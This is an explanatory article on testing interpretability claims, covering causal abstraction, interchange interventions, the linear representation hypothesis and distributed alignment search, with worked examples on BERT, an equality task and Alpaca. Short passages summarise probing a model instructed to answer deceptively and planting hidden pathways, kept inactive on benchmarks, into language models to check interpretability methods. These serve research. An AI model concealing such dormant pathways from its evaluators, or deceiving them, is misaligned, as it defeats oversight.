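# Causal abstraction and the linear representation hypothesis as tests of interpretability claims

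## How to test whether a feature inside a network drives its behaviour

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing explanations of what a neural network computes internally. A researcher writes down a small algorithm, matches its variables with parts of the network, and changes those parts while the network runs. If the explanation is right, the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The linear representation hypothesis is the separate claim that those parts are directions in the space of the network's internal states. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks' internal workings produce their outputs, and researchers often combine them.

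Such tests matter because two networks can behave alike for different reasons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on a superficial correlate such as the mention of a particular demographic group. A model that relies on the representation of toxicity is far more likely to behave well on untested requests.

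### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change. A claim that a network represents some property of its input is therefore a claim about its activations.

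Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a separate vector of activations for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this vector as a running sum, called the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it:

state after this layer = state after the previous layer + attention output + MLP output

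Attention mainly brings in information from other token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at one position. A location in a transformer is therefore a layer and a token position, such as layer 8 at the last token. Attention can make the same fact available at several locations, so changing one may leave the others intact.

### What it means to mediate a behaviour

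A feature is a property of the input or output that, according to some claim, part of the activations represents: the sum of two numbers, say, or the truth of a statement. The feature mediates a behaviour when the input's effect on the output passes through it. Mediation comes in degrees, and Mueller and colleagues measure it with the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the candidate mediator, and m is a measurement of the output, such as the probability of a particular word. The first term comes from an ordinary run, in which z takes its natural value z₁. For the second term, the researcher sets z to another value, z₂, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The mediator can be a whole layer, one neuron, or a direction that spans many neurons.

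### Why a probe cannot establish it

The older way to look for a feature is to train a probe, a small model (often a logistic regression) that predicts the property from the activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a tiny network in which a probe perfectly predicts information that has no effect on the network's output.

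The network takes three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. Its first internal neuron computes x + y, its second computes x + y + z, and its third copies z. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the second neuron's value. For the input (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 3, 6 and 3. A probe on the first neuron recovers x + y without error for every input. But forcing that neuron from 3 to 9 leaves the output at 6, so its indirect effect is zero. Forcing the second neuron from 6 to 15 changes the output to 15, an indirect effect of 6 − 15 = −9.

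One problem is that a probe can do the computation itself. A linear probe will recover x + y from any activation that stores x and y separately, even if the network never adds just those two.

A similar gap appears in full-sized models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to answer deceptively, judged factual statements. They split the model's activations into 16,384 directions with a sparse autoencoder, which learns without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then ranked the directions twice, by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to small changes in them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing sixteen directions ranked high on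 both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing a larger shared set of 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing an equal number of directions ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, compared with 1% for random directions.

The shared set had a strong effect partly because the researchers chose it for its influence on the answer. The weak effect of the probe-only set is more informative, because removing those directions moved the probe's own reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones did, but changed fewer answers. The probe had some value, since 6% is well above chance, but its weights were a poor guide to what the model used.

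### The interchange intervention

An indirect effect shows that a location matters, but not what it represents. The second neuron's large effect in the tiny network therefore doesn't confirm that it represents x + y. A stricter test requires predicting which output will result from changing the neuron's value.

Geiger and colleagues explain the test with another network that adds three digits, but whose inner workings are unknown. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y, holds the subtotal, and then adds z, as a person might. This algorithm is the high-level causal model. An alignment map assigns its variables to locations in the network, with the subtotal at L1 and z at L2. The experiment on L1 has three steps.

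1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activation at L1.
2. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and overwrite the activation at L1 with the recorded one.
3. Let the run finish and read the output.

In the algorithm, the same swap sets the subtotal to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves z at 3, so the network should output 12. This procedure is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The experimenter doesn't need to know how the network encodes 9, because the encoding comes from the source run.

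An output of 12 would mean that the network took the subtotal from L1, but not z. The result about z is useful because the activation at L1 might well correlate with z, and a probe there might find it. If the network instead outputs 6, the answer for the base input, then either L1 plays no part in the result or another location holds the same subtotal and makes up for the change. An output of 15, the answer for the source input, would suggest that L1 already contains the full sum.

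One swap is not enough, however. In this pair of inputs, each source digit exceeds the matching base digit by 3, so several rival hypotheses predict the same number. With a second source, (7, 5, 4), they predict different numbers.

| What L1 contributes to the sum | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (7, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y (the hypothesis) | 12 | 15 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
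| y + z | 12 | 10 |
| x only | 9 | 12 |
| y only | 9 | 9 |
| z only | 9 | 7 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |
| nothing | 6 | 6 |

An output that fits no row, such as 40, would suggest a different algorithm, or a mixture of activations that the later layers cannot process normally. Establishing the full claim requires testing every pair of inputs. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs to test for L1, and the same number for L2. If all the outputs match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that interventions on its variables and on the matching parts of the network have matching effects.

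### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks seldom match an algorithm on every pair of inputs, so researchers report how often they match. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

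The two scores can differ widely. For example, a network could store the subtotal x + y at L1 only up to 10, keep any excess elsewhere, and add both to z at the end. It would get every sum right. Five invented swaps at L1 give the following results.

| Base | Source | Algorithm | Network | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | yes |
| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 5, 4) | 15 | 13 | no |
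| (2, 2, 5) | (3, 1, 9) | 9 | 9 | yes |
| (8, 6, 1) | (2, 3, 7) | 6 | 10 | no |
| (0, 4, 4) | (6, 1, 2) | 11 | 11 | yes |

In the second row, the source subtotal is 12, but L1 carries only 10 of it. In the fourth, L1 carries the full source subtotal of 5, but an excess of 4 from the base run remains in the other location. The IIA is three out of five, or 60%, although the network's ordinary accuracy is perfect.

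Every swap matches when x + y is at most 10 in both inputs, so the algorithm correctly describes the network on that part of its inputs. The percentage alone doesn't show this, because a network that failed haphazardly could also score 60%. It also counts matches like the one in the third row, where both inputs have a subtotal of 4. The algorithm predicts no change there, so a location with no influence at all would pass. With random digits this happens in 6.7% of swaps, but in a task with only two possible answers it can happen in half of them, which makes a raw IIA of 60% much less impressive there than in addition.

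### Why directions help

The addition example assumes that L1 holds the subtotal and little else. But a residual-stream vector in a language model carries many features, so replacing the whole vector replaces all of them. Replacing the activation of a single neuron often has the same problem, because one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions or linear subspaces in activation space. The strong form covers all the features a network uses, and the weak form covers only some of them.

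A direction gives an intervention something definite to act on. Let φ be a vector of length 1 that points along the proposed direction, and h the activation. The product φ·h measures how much of the concept is present. Adding a multiple of φ to h should raise or lower that amount, and a vector that someone adds for this purpose is a steering vector. An interchange intervention can also exchange this one quantity between two inputs:

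new h = h(base) + [φ·h(source) − φ·h(base)] φ

Everything orthogonal to φ keeps its base value. An experimenter told only that a model represents sentiment in its middle layers would not know what to swap.

The hypothesis must be stated more precisely before an experiment can refute it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that no counterexample can refute the weak form, which says only that some features are represented linearly, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature isn't one of them. They propose that each claim name its model, location, feature and dataset. They also separate whether a representation has formed, meaning that a linear readout can recover the feature, from whether the network uses it to produce the output. A probe provides evidence about whether the representation has formed, while testing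 whether the network uses it calls for an intervention.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers use swaps to test explanations, but they also need to check that swaps can tell true explanations from false ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) observe in *INTERPBENCH* that researchers cannot check a method this way on the models they care about, because they do not know those models' true mechanisms. They need a network whose mechanism they know independently of the method, and there are four ways to get one.

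The most certain way to check a method for testing features is to try it on a network with a known mechanism built in. Geiger and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, set the weights of a small network by hand so that it compares two pairs of shapes in a prescribed way, and the tool Tracr compiles short programs into transformers. If a method rejects the correct algorithm on such a network, the method is wrong. If it accepts the algorithm, that is less conclusive, because the method may still fail on trained networks. Gupta and colleagues note that most weights and activations in Tracr's transformers are zero, which makes them quite unlike networks that learned from data.

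Training a network to implement a known mechanism makes the network more realistic but the guarantee somewhat weaker. Interchange intervention training applies the same swaps to the network and to a chosen algorithm, and penalises the network when their outputs differ. Gupta and colleagues found that parts of the network with no counterpart in the algorithm could still influence the output, so their stricter version also swaps those parts and penalises any resulting change. They trained their main models until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on validation data. This is strong evidence, but it covers only the kind of inputs they used and relies on the same family of interventions that the benchmark is meant to test.

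A third approach adds pathways to a pretrained model but otherwise leaves it almost unchanged. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models, with thresholds that keep them inactive on every benchmark prompt, though an intervention can still activate them. By comparing the results with the pathways on and off, Liu and Chen determine exactly whether an intervention succeeded because of them. The test covers only the planted pathways. The model's natural mechanism remains unknown, so an intervention that avoids those pathways may still have succeeded for some other wrong reason.

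The last option is to rely on earlier reverse-engineering. Researchers have published circuits, meaning sets of components and connections, for several behaviours of ordinary language models. One is indirect object identification, in which the model completes "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". This option uses realistic models, but the circuits are themselves findings, and much of the evidence for them came from interventions. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, therefore treat published circuits as reference points and score them by the same behavioural test as their rivals. The circuit for indirect object identification reproduced the model's answers on 99% of fresh prompts. This supports the circuit but doesn't rule out a different one that does equally well. When a new method disagrees with a published circuit, either the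 method or the earlier analysis may be wrong, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

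## A BERT classifier tested against a written-down logic

Geiger, Lu and colleagues used the three-digit network to explain the interchange intervention. In the main experiment of their 2021 paper, they applied the intervention to BERT, a transformer language model that Google released in 2018. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on a dataset whose correct answers come from an explicit algorithm. The algorithm gave them a detailed hypothesis about what BERT might compute, although nobody had built that algorithm into BERT.

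### The task and its logic

The dataset is Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI). Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the classifier must answer "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". A program writes the sentences from a template with a subject, a verb, an object, optional modifiers, and quantifiers such as "every", "some" and "no". Because both sentences follow the template, each phrase in the premise has a counterpart in the hypothesis.

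A natural logic determines the labels by comparing matching phrases from the bottom of a tree to the top. An invented pair in the same style illustrates this.

| Node of the tree | Premise | Hypothesis | Premise phrase is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | stale bread | bread | narrower |
| Verb phrase | eats some stale bread | eats some bread | narrower |
| Whole sentence | every baker eats some stale bread | every baker eats some bread | narrower: entailment |

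All stale bread is bread, so the first phrase is narrower than the second. Adding "some" and then "every baker" preserves that relation. "No baker" would reverse it, and the answer would be "neutral", since bakers who eat no stale bread may still eat fresh bread.

BERT answered 88.5% of the test set correctly. A BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, got 46.3% right. BERT's score shows that it learned most of the task, but it does not show that BERT compares phrases and combines the results as the tree does.

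### When an algorithm describes a network

Geiger and colleagues compare the tree of relations with BERT's network of activations by describing both as causal models, also known as structural causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the others. Every node of the natural logic tree is a variable, and so is every activation in BERT, where the weights determine the mechanisms. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so that the variable keeps that value whatever the input.

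Suppose that N is one node of the tree, such as the relation between the object noun phrases, and that L is the location in BERT matched with it. The hypothesis is that for every base input b and every source input s,

BERT(b, with L set to its value on s) = logic(b, with N set to its value on s)

A good source for the bread example is a second invented pair, "no doctor sells some fruit" and "no doctor sells some ripe fruit" (with "some" meaning "any"). The premise's object phrase is broader than the hypothesis's, but "no doctor" reverses the relation, so the answer is again "entailment". Putting "broader" into the bread example changes its answer to "neutral", because eating some bread doesn't imply eating stale bread. If L carried only the final answer, the swap would leave "entailment" in place, because both pairs have that label. The swap therefore distinguishes a location that holds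 the object relation from one that holds only the answer.

The equation is one case of a more general relation, constructive abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues trace to work by Beckers and Halpern in 2019. An alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables. The groups can't overlap, and a leftover group holds whatever the algorithm ignores. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the alignment covers,

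τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

In this equation, L is the whole network and H is the algorithm. Solve returns the values of all variables once the mechanisms have run, τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values, and ω(i) is the algorithm's counterpart of the intervention i. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it.

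Beckers and Halpern required the translation to cover every possible activation, but Geiger and colleagues require it to cover only those that some input produces. They assign each of these the value that the algorithm's variable takes on the same input. This fails if two inputs produce the same activation but different values in the algorithm. That seldom happens, because activations are long lists of real numbers, so almost any location passes this step, and we must rely almost entirely on the swaps to reject wrong hypotheses.

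Requiring agreement under intervention is much stricter than requiring agreement on outputs. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values. Their example is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. Its three neurons hold x − y, y − x and x + y, with negative values replaced by zero, and its output is half their sum. For (3, 4), the neurons hold 0, 1 and 7, so the output is 4. The alignment ignores the third neuron, merges the other two into one variable, and reduces that variable to a yes or no for whether x is larger. The resulting algorithm outputs x if yes and y if no.

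That algorithm gives the right output for every input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction, but it fails an interchange intervention. For the source (7, 2), the first two neurons hold 5 and 0. Inserting those values into the run on (3, 4) makes the network output (5 + 0 + 7)/2 = 6, while the algorithm, with its variable set to "yes", outputs 3. The version before the last simplification keeps the size of the difference as well as its sign, so it also outputs 6.

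### Searching a million pairs for a match

A transformer could store the relation between two phrases in many places, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore searched over candidate locations for each node of the tree, each location being a combination of layer and token position. They paired each of 1,000 examples, as a base, with each of the same 1,000 as a source, which gives a million ordered pairs at each location.

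As in the addition example, many of those pairs reveal little because the algorithm predicts that the swap won't change the answer. The informative pairs are the "impactful" ones, where it predicts a change.

A location can be of interest without passing on all million pairs, so Geiger, Lu and colleagues looked for a subset of examples on which the abstraction holds exactly. They treated each example as a point in a graph and joined two points if the swap succeeded in both directions. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another. Within a clique, the network gives the answer that the logic predicts whichever example is the base and whichever other example is the source. The size of the largest clique measures how far the abstraction extends.

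This measure distinguishes cases that interchange intervention accuracy treats alike. Six examples form 15 pairs, and 12 successes among them make 80% in either of these invented cases:

- The three failures all involve the same example. The other five form a clique, so the algorithm describes the network perfectly once that example is set aside.
- The three failures involve six different examples. The largest clique has only three members, one from each failing pair.

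The measure is also strict. A clique of 300 among 1,000 examples contains only 9% of the ordered pairs, but it is far larger than chance would produce. If swaps succeeded at random for half of the pairs, the largest clique would have about 15 members.

A large clique can also be uninformative if none of its swaps should change the answer. Suppose 300 examples each have the same object phrase in the premise and the hypothesis. Every swap among them should leave the answer unchanged, so even a location that has no effect on the answer yields a clique of 300, provided the network classifies those examples correctly. The size of a clique therefore means little without the number of impactful pairs in it.

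### Where BERT matched the tree

BERT matched only parts of the tree. The match for the object noun phrase was at layer 4, early in the network. This is plausible because, in the logic, this relation must be computed before the relation between the verb phrases or the sentences. The BiLSTM showed none of the tree's structure.

Accuracy explains part of the difference between the networks. Swapping an example with itself tests only ordinary accuracy, so a clique can contain only examples that the network classifies correctly. On a sample where the BiLSTM is right 46.3% of the time, its largest clique can't exceed that share of the examples, however it computes its answers. A clique could still be large within that limit, so low accuracy alone doesn't explain the complete absence of structure. The comparison also doesn't show that transformers in general learn such trees, because it involves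 one network of each kind on one artificial task.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues also ran the search on a BERT that had not been fine-tuned on the task. This is a useful control because the network has the same layers and candidate locations as the fine-tuned one, so the search has as many chances to find a match by luck. The control is weaker to the extent that the network gets more answers wrong. A better control would be a network that does the task as well as the fine-tuned BERT but is known to use a different algorithm.

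### Probes and gradients on the same network

Probes on the same networks found information about the tree's nodes almost everywhere. This is unsurprising, since attention copies information between positions and a probe can itself compute the relation. The probes therefore couldn't identify where BERT's answer depended on a node, whereas the swaps ruled out most locations.

Integrated gradients, a method for dividing credit for an output among neurons, comes closer to a causal test. The researcher chooses a baseline value for each neuron, such as zero, and moves all the neurons in a straight line from the baseline y′ to their actual values y. The credit for neuron i is

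IGᵢ = (yᵢ − y′ᵢ) × the average, along that line, of the output's rate of change with respect to neuron i

The credits always add up to the difference between the output at y and the output at y′. In the tiny network from the previous section, the neurons held 3, 6 and 3 and had output weights of 0, 1 and 0, so a baseline of zero gives credits of 0, 6 and 0. The method correctly gives no credit to the first neuron, which a probe would have identified as holding x + y.

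Like an indirect effect, those credits don't show what a neuron represents. Geiger and colleagues point out that the choice of baseline can bring the method closer to an interchange intervention. If the baseline is the activation from a source input, the credits add up to the exact effect of swapping in that activation. For the source (4, 5, 6), the second neuron's baseline is 15 and its credit is 6 − 15 = −9, the same as its indirect effect. Calculating a swap this way takes many gradient calculations, while one altered run gives the same result directly.

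### What a partial match supports

A large clique with many impactful pairs supports the claim that, on these examples, the activation at this location plays the role of this node, but not the broader claim that BERT implements natural logic. For example, a match for the object noun phrase doesn't show how BERT combines that relation with the quantifier and the verb. A different algorithm could use the same relation but combine it differently.

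The subset is also hard to interpret. A clique is a list of examples, and the list alone doesn't show whether the abstraction will hold for a new one. To predict that, a researcher would have to find a rule for what the members have in common, perhaps a particular quantifier or the absence of a negation, and test it on new examples. Without such a rule, the subset could be a collection of unrelated cases in which the network happens to behave as predicted.

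Searching over locations adds a similar problem. The more locations a researcher tries, the more likely the best one is to look good by luck, so its score on the examples used for the search will tend to be too high. To get a fair estimate, the researcher would settle on a location first and then repeat the swaps on fresh examples.

A failed search is no more conclusive, because swapping a whole vector can make the model answer wrongly even if the model represents the node. The BiLSTM might therefore have represented part of the tree in a form that swapping whole vectors couldn't isolate. The next section covers learned subspaces, which address this problem.

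### From one experiment to a general theory

Under the general theory, which Geiger and colleagues published in its final form in 2025, an algorithm can describe a network more or less accurately. Scoring that accuracy requires three choices: how to compare the network's result with the algorithm's, which interventions to try and how often, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy is the score produced by one set of these choices.

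How well an algorithm appears to match a network can depend heavily on the error measure and the input distribution. Suppose a network adds two digits correctly, while the proposed algorithm drops the carry, so that 7 + 5 gives 2. If all 100 pairs of digits are equally likely, the algorithm is right for 55 and off by 10 for the other 45. Its accuracy is 55%, its average error is 4.5, and its largest error is 10. If only digits below 5 occur, there is never a carry, so the algorithm is always right.

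Unusually, the clique measure fixes the score at 100% and looks for the largest set of examples that achieves it, so the data determine which interventions count. Geiger and colleagues would rather choose the interventions according to the explanation's purpose, and note that safety might require a perfectly faithful explanation for some kinds of input and less for others. An average over all inputs can't guarantee that, because the failures may be concentrated among the inputs that matter most. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, answering questions about fairness or safe deployment requires explanations that are faithful to the network's low-level details but stated in higher-level terms.

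The theory also covers methods that researchers developed separately. Geiger and colleagues show that each method tests some algorithm against the network, though the algorithm is often very simple.

| Method | What the researcher does | Algorithm under test | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input | Input leads to output | Everything that happens in between |
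| Mediation analysis | Swaps a component's activation between two inputs | Input leads to component, which leads to output | What the component represents |
| Concept erasure | Removes information about a concept from an activation | Normal behaviour with a switch that impairs it | How the network uses the concept |
| Circuit analysis | Disables all connections outside a proposed circuit | Normal behaviour with a switch that preserves only one task | What each part of the circuit computes |
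| Causal scrubbing | Swaps activations between inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent, and randomises the rest | The same kind of switch | Whether changing a variable changes the answer as predicted |

Causal scrubbing is the method most similar to the BERT experiment, since it starts from a detailed algorithm. In MQNLI, it would exchange the layer-4 activation only between examples with the same object relation and check that the answers stayed the same. The BERT experiment also exchanges activations between examples with different relations and checks for a particular new answer. Scrubbing can't confirm a prediction of that kind, because it uses the algorithm to choose the source inputs but never intervenes on the algorithm itself.

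The older definition of an alignment gave each variable a separate group of neurons, but in practice one neuron often helps to represent several features. The 2025 theory removes this limitation by allowing an intervention to edit part of a value and leave the rest alone. Geiger and colleagues give the example of setting one digit of a number, whatever the other digits are. Changing the tens digit of 342 to 7 gives 372. Such edits behave like interventions on separate variables if edits to different digits give the same result in either order and a second edit to the same digit erases the first.

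Only directions at right angles in activation space meet both conditions, because at any other angle, setting the amount along one direction also changes the amount along the other. If the linear representation hypothesis is correct, rotating the coordinate axes of activation space should be enough to separate a network's features. Geiger and colleagues consider that assumption too restrictive to build into the theory, so they allow any reversible transformation of the activations. This accommodates features that aren't directions, but it also makes it easier to fit an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

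## Variables spread over many neurons: the equality task and the Alpaca price task

The search over BERT swapped the whole activation vector at each location. Swapping single neurons or groups of neurons is more selective, but it works only if each variable has its own neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) drops that assumption by looking for a variable along any set of directions in activation space. It finds these directions by gradient descent instead of trying candidates one by one.

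### A variable that no neuron holds

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DAS using a two-neuron network as an example. The network's inputs, p and q, are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1.

H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true", and the network gets all four inputs right. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the neurons hold p and q rotated by 20°.

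Suppose a researcher thinks H₁ holds p. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying p from the source into the base makes both inputs 1, so the algorithm predicts "true".

| State | H₁ | H₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with H₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
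| Base with p's direction from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Swapping the neuron fails because H₂ carries part of p's contribution, and that part keeps its base value. The last row uses a different pair of coordinates, which undo the turn:

Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ = p

Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂ = q

In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing Y₁ gives (1, 1), and rotating back by 20° gives the activations in the last row. The source (1, 0) is a better check, because the base and source runs then both output "false" without the swap. The swap combines p from the source with q from the base, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

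Swapping H₁ gives the correct output for every one of the sixteen ordered pairs of inputs except the pair in the table, so the wrong alignment has an IIA of 94%. Twelve of its fifteen successes are swaps that shouldn't change the answer. Of the four swaps that should change it, three succeed. Swapping Y₁ gives the correct output for all sixteen pairs.

### How DAS finds the directions

In a trained network nobody knows the angle beforehand, and there are far more than two neurons. DAS learns the rotation as follows.

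1. Choose a location with n activations, a variable of the high-level model, and a number k of coordinates to give that variable.
2. Start with an orthogonal matrix R of n rows and n columns. Multiplying by R rotates an activation vector without changing any lengths or angles, and R⁻¹ reverses it exactly.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activations.
4. Replace the chosen k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
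5. Multiply the result by R⁻¹, put it back in the network and finish the base run.
6. Make the same swap in the high-level model and treat its output as the correct answer. The cross-entropy loss is −log of the probability that the network gives this answer: 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1.
7. Adjust R by gradient descent to lower the loss over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.
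8. Stop training and measure IIA on new pairs.

With k = 1, this is the swap along a single direction φ from the first section, and φ is one row of R. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own k coordinates, and each can come from a different source.

Gradient descent makes DAS much faster than an exhaustive search. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS in 502 seconds, while testing all of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32 would take 19 years at one second each.

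The drawback of DAS is that it trains R to produce the outputs that would confirm the hypothesis. It can search a huge number of directions for one that happens to give the right answers, even though it can't add anything to the network. Some learned directions change the output more than swapping the whole state does, as a later section discusses. A DAS score therefore needs to be checked on new inputs and against controls.

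### The equality task

The first real test used a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the answer is whether (a = b) = (c = d). The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and for A, B, C, D, where neither does, but "false" for A, B, C, C, where only the second pair matches. Geiger and colleagues gave each object a random vector and trained a small three-layer network on the task. The network answered perfectly, even for vectors that were not in its training data.

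They compared three algorithms that all solve the task. One computes both comparisons and then compares the results. Another stores only the left comparison, a = b, and leaves the rest to the final step. The third stores only the identity of the first object. Moving a stored value from a source input into a base input can distinguish these algorithms. With A, A, B, B as the base and C, C, D, E as the source, moving the left comparison leaves the answer at "true", since both left pairs match. Moving the identity of the first object produces C, A, B, B, which changes the answer to "false".

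The table gives IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer, where DAS used eight coordinates for each variable. One baseline tried windows of neighbouring neurons. The other replaced the learned rotation with the nearest alignment to individual neurons.

| Algorithm | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Both comparisons | Windows of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
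| Both comparisons | Nearest neurons | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Left comparison | DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Left comparison | Windows of neurons | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Left comparison | Nearest neurons | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| First object | DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| First object | Windows of neurons | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| First object | Nearest neurons | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Only DAS shows that the first layer holds both comparisons. The later layers have probably merged them, since a location that holds only the final answer would score 0.50 for the left comparison.

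These figures are the best of three runs, and they come from the same pairs used to train the rotation. Testing on training data would be a serious flaw with a large model, but it matters little here because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 free parameters and could hardly have memorised 640,000 pairs.

The random-network control addresses a different risk, that DAS might find a suitable direction in any network. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks, which answer at the chance rate of 50%. IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose once the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a very wide random layer has so many directions to choose from. The equality networks, with 16 or 32 neurons per layer, are far narrower than that, but the layers of language models are much wider than those of the equality networks.

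### A perfect score for the wrong description

IIA also doesn't establish what a region stores. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a simpler inference dataset than the one in the previous section. Each hypothesis differs from its premise in one word, such as "car" for "taxi", and some pairs contain a negation. The algorithm's two yes/no variables are whether the first word entails the second and whether there is a negation. IIA was 1.00 at layer 9, with 256 of the 768 coordinates for each variable.

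They then trained a second rotation inside the region for word entailment, to see whether half of it held the identity of just one word. It did, with an IIA of 0.98. The region was storing the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. Swapping both words also changes their relation, so the first test would have succeeded whether the region stored the relation or only the words. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of about 0.51, so that network seems to store whether two objects match, separately from what the objects are.

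### Letting the search choose the size

DAS requires the researcher to fix k. In a layer of 1,024 activations that means up to 1,024 separate searches, or a guess. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size a learned quantity and called the method Boundless DAS. Each rotated coordinate gets a mask m between 0 and 1, and the swap becomes a weighted mixture:

new coordinate = (1 − m) × base + m × source

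The mask is close to 1 inside a learned boundary and close to 0 outside it. A temperature β controls how sharp the edge is. If the boundary is at 300 and β = 50, coordinate 290 has a mask of 0.55 and coordinate 310 has a mask of 0.45. This soft edge lets gradient descent move the boundary. Training lowers β to 0.1, which makes the two masks almost exactly 1 and 0. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues round every mask to 0 or 1.

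### Alpaca and the price bracket

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contains an instruction to answer "yes" if an item costs between two amounts, such as $2.50 and $7.50, and "no" otherwise, followed by the item's price. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly without training on the task.

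They tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

| Algorithm | What the swapped variables hold | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the bracket | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
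| Bracket identity | The bracket itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

One training pair shows what success requires. The base has a bracket of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, which is too low. The source has a bracket of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50, which is too high. The right answer to both is "no". But the source price is above the source's lower bound, and moving that fact into the base should change the base's answer to "yes".

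The two boundary algorithms passed, but they don't compete with each other, since the second just adds a variable to the first. The other two are further from passing than they look, because they beat a random rotation by only 0.10 and 0.12, compared with 0.40 and 0.36 for the boundary algorithms. Their failure applies only to the positions Wu and colleagues searched, from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The bracket comes earlier, so Alpaca could represent the bracket or its midpoint at those earlier tokens and use attention to read it from there.

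The boundary variables were clearest just after the price, around layer 10, and appeared again in later layers at the last token. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca compares the price with the bounds immediately after processing it, and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer.

### Whether the alignment carries over

A rotation of Alpaca's 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million free parameters, and Wu and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples. Tests on new data therefore matter much more than they did for the equality network, where training examples outnumbered the rotation's parameters. The main scores come from 1,000 held-out examples, and Wu and colleagues also ran tests with the prompts changed in three ways.

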